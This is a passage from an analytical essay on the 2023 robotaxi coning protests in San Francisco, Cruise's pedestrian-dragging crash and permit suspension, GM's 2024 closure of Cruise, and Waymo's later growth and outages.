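These numbers overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. In July, a member of the group said the cars often failed and blocked buses "basically every night". Cruise's own figure works out to nearly one retrieval a day, so the cars did fail often. The operators reported far fewer than one blocked bus a night. Their reports probably miss some cases, and until August Cruise could charge for driverless rides only late at night, when few buses run. Even so, the member was probably exaggerating about the buses.

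The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. On July 26, 2023, a Cruise car drove into the scene of a fire, and getting it out by remote direction took 30 minutes. Two days later, another partly blocked a lane beside a parked fire truck for 17 minutes. Cruise's internal target for retrieving a car was 10 minutes, but the city pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute.

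None of the counts is a rate, because nobody compared them with the miles the cars had driven or with how often human drivers block fire trucks. The city's figures came from complaints, which it warned understated the problem because crossing guards and police officers had no time to file reports. More complaints could also mean that more cars were on the street or that more people were paying attention to them. Safe Street Rebel's catalogue has the further weakness that its compilers were campaigning against the cars.

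The city and Koopman and Widen disagree on how often human drivers make the same mistakes. City officials wrote that many of the incidents never happen with human drivers, who respond at once when a firefighter waves them away. Koopman and Widen, who are critical of the industry, acknowledge that human drivers make every type of mistake they describe, and that many of the situations harmed nobody. The city is probably right at least that human drivers respond faster, because a firefighter can talk to a driver through the window, while a message to a Cruise car often had to go through the city's radio system to a remote adviser.

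Later events involving Waymo support the claim about blockages much better than the crash does. In its August 2023 letter, the city had urged NHTSA to investigate what would happen to driverless cars in a power cut. In December 2025, Waymo's cars "caused chaos during mass power outage" in San Francisco, according to an AP headline cited in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on stopped driverless cars. On July 4, 2026, some of Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the city, Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. In November, a Waymo there tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic, according to Woodard (2026) in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the cars as still encountering situations they have no script for.

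None of this contradicts Waymo's crash figures, because a car that stops whenever its software can't determine how to proceed will rarely hit anyone but will often be in the way.

### Did the complaints make the cars more dangerous?

Awkwardly for those who had complained about stalled robotaxis, Koopman conjectures that their criticism was "possibly" why Cruise had its cars pull over after a side impact without waiting for a human to look.

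Quinn Emanuel's report gives no reason for the design beyond the wish to reach a "minimal risk condition". In the public version of its answers to NHTSA, Cruise blacked out the decision trees that governed how its cars stopped, so outsiders could not trace the reasoning there either. If Cruise chose the design before the summer of 2023, coning cannot have influenced it, though the city's complaints, which began by September 2022, might have. Cruise may also have chosen it without outside pressure, because moving a car out of traffic after a minor collision is an ordinary goal.

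If the conjecture is true, the activists would have been right that the cars blocked streets, and their complaint would have been a small part of the pressure behind a design that badly hurt someone. That would not make them responsible for the injury. The decision was Cruise's, and Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help after a collision is justified "regardless of public pressure". But the crash would not have proved all the complaints right at once, because a car that waits for help after every collision will block more streets.

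Koopman's remedy is to put a safety driver in the car. This avoids the conflict because a driver could have prevented the dragging as well as many of the lane blockages.

### Approval over the city's objections

The crash partly supports the complaint that a state body had imposed the cars on San Francisco. City officials had asked the CPUC to make the companies meet safety requirements first and expand in steps, but the CPUC refused. The city asked it to reconsider on September 11, and the commission had not acted on that request when the DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, 75 days after the CPUC's vote. The city clearly judged Cruise's readiness better than the CPUC did.

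A different vote might not have prevented the crash, because Cruise would still have had the DMV's permits to drive without a human. The agency that stopped Cruise was also a state body, which counts against the view that the state was incapable of restraining the companies. No crash could settle the question of consent, which is whether a city should have a veto over what drives on its streets. San Francisco still has to take its complaints to the state. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie did so after the July 4 stalls.

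### Surveillance and car use

The activists had accused the companies of sharing their cars' street recordings with the police. The crash provided no evidence for or against this. It showed only that a Cruise car could film a street from nine cameras at once, which nobody had denied, and the recording in this case mainly damaged Cruise.

The argument about car use also remains unresolved. Koopman and Widen base a version of it on safety. Public transit is far safer than human-driven cars, so robotaxis only as safe as human drivers could increase deaths by drawing passengers away from buses and trains. They could also weaken transit by taking its fares. Koopman and Widen present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it. Waymo's crash record somewhat weakens the point about deaths, since its cars are much safer than human drivers, but it doesn't address the harm to transit from losing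 passengers. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, was still making the broader case in November 2026, this time in San Diego, where climate advocates want safer streets and better transit instead of robotaxis.

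## Why Cruise withdrew and whether coning played a part

In the summer of 2023, Cruise was the larger of San Francisco's two robotaxi companies, with permission to run about 300 cars while Waymo ran about 100. In July, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told investors that the fleet would be several times bigger within six months, according to Michigan Public. Executives at Cruise and General Motors talked about making $1 billion by 2025 and $50 billion by 2030, the reporter Joshua Bote recalled in KQED's *After Cruise's Implosion, What's Next for Robotaxis?* (2024). General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

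### From the suspension to the closure

Vogt resigned on Sunday, November 19, 2023, less than four weeks after the DMV's order. He gave no reason, and wrote that Cruise was "still just getting started" (Los Angeles Times, *Cruise CEO and co-founder resigns after self-driving cars suspended in California*, 2023). His co-founder Daniel Kan, the chief product officer, resigned the next day. On December 13 the company dismissed nine more executives (Lynch, *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens*, 2023). They included the heads of legal affairs and the chief operating officer, Gil West, who had decided with Vogt the day after the crash not to ground the fleet. By late January, 11 employees who had some part in briefing regulators had left, according to Quinn Emanuel's report. Those departures, at least, resulted from how the company had handled the crash.

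The day after it dismissed the executives, Cruise announced it was cutting 24% of its staff, or about 900 of 3,800 people. Most of those laid off worked in commercial operations and related corporate jobs, Shepardson (2023) reported for Reuters. In late November, General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, had already told investors that Cruise would expand more slowly once it resumed and that spending would be "substantially lower" in 2024, according to CNN's *GM self-driving arm Cruise is laying off 24% of its workforce* (2023). Michigan Public put the spending cut at hundreds of millions of dollars.

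General Motors still said it was committed to Cruise, and Cruise planned to come back in a single, smaller city. During 2024, Cruise began testing again in Houston and elsewhere. Until that December, it said it would relaunch the robotaxi service, according to *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024).

On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop paying for robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to scale the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It planned to combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance for personal cars, building on Super Cruise, a hands-off system it already sold in more than 20 models. It expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since buying the company in 2016, and *GM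 to retreat from robotaxis* (Krisher, 2024) described the unit as "money-losing".

### How much the crash had to do with it

Several facts suggest that General Motors' decision to close Cruise in December 2024 was separate from the suspension. No regulator forced the closure. The DMV's order applied only in California and left Cruise a way to get its permits back. Cruise was already testing in other states, and General Motors had kept funding it, at a lower level, for more than a year after the suspension. General Motors' announcement did not mention the crash, the suspension or any protest, but that is weak evidence because a company closing a business has no reason to bring up its worst accident.

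The stated reasons are also believable on their own. Michigan Public cited a *New York Times* report that remote workers had to help Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. A driverless taxi that needs help that often still has labor costs, and fixing this would have taken more of the time and money that General Motors no longer wanted to spend.

Still, the crash probably contributed to those reasons. Cruise spent 2024 working to resume testing, while Waymo was carrying about 100,000 passengers a month at the start of that year and growing fast. Cruise would have found the market less "competitive" if it had not lost a year. General Motors might have quit anyway, because the losses were large and the revenue forecasts now look unrealistic. The crash and the suspension most likely hastened the withdrawal without making it inevitable.

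### Whose decision coning could have changed

The activists stopped too few cars, for too short a time, to bring Cruise down directly. If coning contributed, it must have done so by influencing someone whose decision mattered.

The Week of Cone targeted the CPUC, which approved the expansion anyway. At most, the group could claim to have delayed the approval by four weeks.

The DMV matters far more, because it stopped Cruise. Its orders cited the crash and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging. The DMV may have had other reasons that it left out of the orders, but internal messages in Quinn Emanuel's report give some idea of its thinking. On October 3, the morning after the crash, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices for a previously arranged meeting about expanding the fleet in San Francisco. As late as October 16, a DMV official told Cruise that the agency wanted to finish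 dealing with the crash before moving on to the company's "ramp up plan". So almost three months after the Week of Cone, and despite having capped the fleet in August, the DMV was still discussing growth with Cruise. That makes it unlikely that the protest had turned the agency against the company.

The officials' anger was about the video. One from the California Highway Patrol told Cruise that they felt they had been "punked". On October 23, a political consultant working for Cruise relayed word from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it did not believe it had seen the full video. The message was second-hand, but it matches the order the DMV issued the next day. Vogt then phoned the DMV's director to ask for an alternative, a call he later described as a "Hail Mary".

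Some people at Cruise suspected outside pressure. When NHTSA was about to open its investigation, an employee wrote that pressure was coming from the agency's "front office" and was no doubt the work of "the safety advocates/trial bar". The employee was guessing, and more likely meant national safety groups and plaintiffs' lawyers than Safe Street Rebel.

Safe Street Rebel also coned Waymo's cars, and Waymo faced the same CPUC, DMV and hostile fire chief, yet it kept its permits and grew. So coning was not enough to bring down a robotaxi company. Cruise differed from Waymo because of the crash and its conduct afterward. The comparison doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since coning may have added to the city's annoyance with robotaxis and made people less forgiving when a Cruise car dragged a woman.

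### The case for an indirect effect

That smaller effect would have had to come through publicity, which coning certainly produced. Fortune (2023) reported that the group's instructional video disappeared from TikTok but kept circulating on other platforms. NPR, according to the transcript on LAist, called coning a "viral sensation" and played clips of news anchors, one of whom said the cones proved that the technology was "not ready for prime time". Through such coverage, people far from San Francisco who had never seen a robotaxi learned that a cone could stop one.

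Missy Cummings, in a remark quoted by NPR, seems to have treated the cones as a sign that the companies had lost the public's goodwill. On that reading, coning was a symptom of Cruise's trouble and did not necessarily worsen it. When Cummings explained why Cruise in particular had failed, she talked about its haste. She called the company "the bull in a china shop" and said that when she and others discussed which company would have the worst accident, "everyone knew it was going to be Cruise".

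Cruise also got plenty of bad publicity that had nothing to do with coning. In the KQED interview, Bote, who covered robotaxis for the *San Francisco Standard*, described cars that blocked an intersection near a music festival, got stuck in wet concrete and tangled themselves in electrical wires. He called October 2 the turning point and did not mention coning. To show that coning turned the public against Cruise, one would have to separate its effect from that of the stalled cars, which would have been in the news anyway.

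Coning could have contributed indirectly to the omission that led to the permit suspension, if a summer of mockery had made Cruise's leaders so eager to clear their car of blame that they left the dragging out of their account of the crash.

The phrase "under siege" doesn't support this when read in context. Prashanthi Raman, the vice president of global government affairs, used it in an exchange that began at 11:50 p.m. on October 2, while complaining about "these headlines/media stories". Her colleague David Estrada had just warned that Cruise would get "walloped by media and enemies", without saying who the enemies were. The only local adversary Quinn Emanuel identifies is the city's transit agency. The crash had also brought the biggest spike in coverage of any incident in Cruise's history, with 165 press items and more than 2,500 mentions on social media. That coverage is enough to explain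 why executives felt besieged, even without the coning in July.

Quinn Emanuel does not mention coning, protests or Safe Street Rebel in its findings or recommendations. This is only weak evidence that coning played no part in the withdrawal, because Cruise had hired the firm to find out what the company had told regulators, not why people in San Francisco disliked it. The firm could have come across a message about cones and had no reason to report it.

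Better evidence would have to come from before the crash. Messages from July or August 2023 might show Cruise's leaders changing what they told reporters or regulators because of the cones. Internal DMV letters might cite the protest as a reason to watch the company more closely. Polls taken before and after the Week of Cone could show whether it changed anyone's mind, and General Motors' board papers could show whether public hostility was a factor in the decision to cut funding. The direct effect looks very unlikely, and without such evidence the indirect effect is only a reasonable conjecture.

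### Waymo's growth after Cruise left

Whatever made Cruise withdraw, Safe Street Rebel got only part of what it wanted. Cruise's departure removed Waymo's main rival, and by early 2024 Bote was calling Waymo the "top dog". Waymo was then carrying about 100,000 passengers a month, which grew to more than a million by late 2025 across the markets it served, according to CPUC data cited by Local News Matters (2026). By then it was providing hundreds of thousands of trips a week, and the CPUC had approved its service on some freeways and to San Jose's airport.

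In August 2025, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, let robotaxi companies onto Market Street as part of a plan to revive downtown. Amazon-owned Zoox had brought its driverless cars to the city, but was still only testing them in June 2025.

That month, protests against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) spread from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and some people attacked Waymo's cars. In Los Angeles they damaged at least six and set fire to some of them, according to *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025). In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service in much of downtown and the Mission District.

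Two Safe Street Rebel organizers commented on the attacks in Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared*. Austin thought it was "very clear that there's significant opposition or dissatisfaction to Waymos". The attacks are weak evidence of that, because the protest was about immigration and an empty car may simply have been an easy target. Anne called the cars "drones on the ground" that go around filming, and blamed federal agents, not the protesters, for the chaos. Neither organizer's published comments included a response to the fact that burning a car is far more serious than coning one.

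Anne's point about surveillance was stronger than the group's had been in 2023. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media had reported that the Los Angeles police used Waymo's video in investigations. Waymo said it gave footage to the police only in response to a valid legal request. The reported use falls well short of what the group had alleged, but it shows that the cars' recordings can become police evidence.

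Other people have since taken up the protest, and on January 14, 2026, members of several advocacy groups held a small rally outside a Waymo depot in the Bayview neighborhood. Local News Matters named two of the groups, the United Front Committee for a Labor Party and the San Francisco Taxi Worker Alliance, but not Safe Street Rebel. Steve Zeltzer of the United Front Committee wanted Waymo to halt all its activities in the city. He argued that a major earthquake would strand its cars as the December blackouts had, but on a larger scale. Mark Gruberg, a taxi driver since 1983, spoke about drivers' jobs and said that disabled passengers were better off with a human driver. Tony Stephens of the American Foundation for the Blind disagreed, saying that robotaxis gave blind people independence and that human drivers had illegally discriminated against them.

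Officials have been more receptive to the complaint about blocked streets. Lurie, who had welcomed the cars to Market Street, criticized Waymo after the blackouts. In July 2026 he asked California's transportation secretary for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards that, like Lurie's request, assume robotaxis will stay, and are meant to keep them out of the way of emergency crews.
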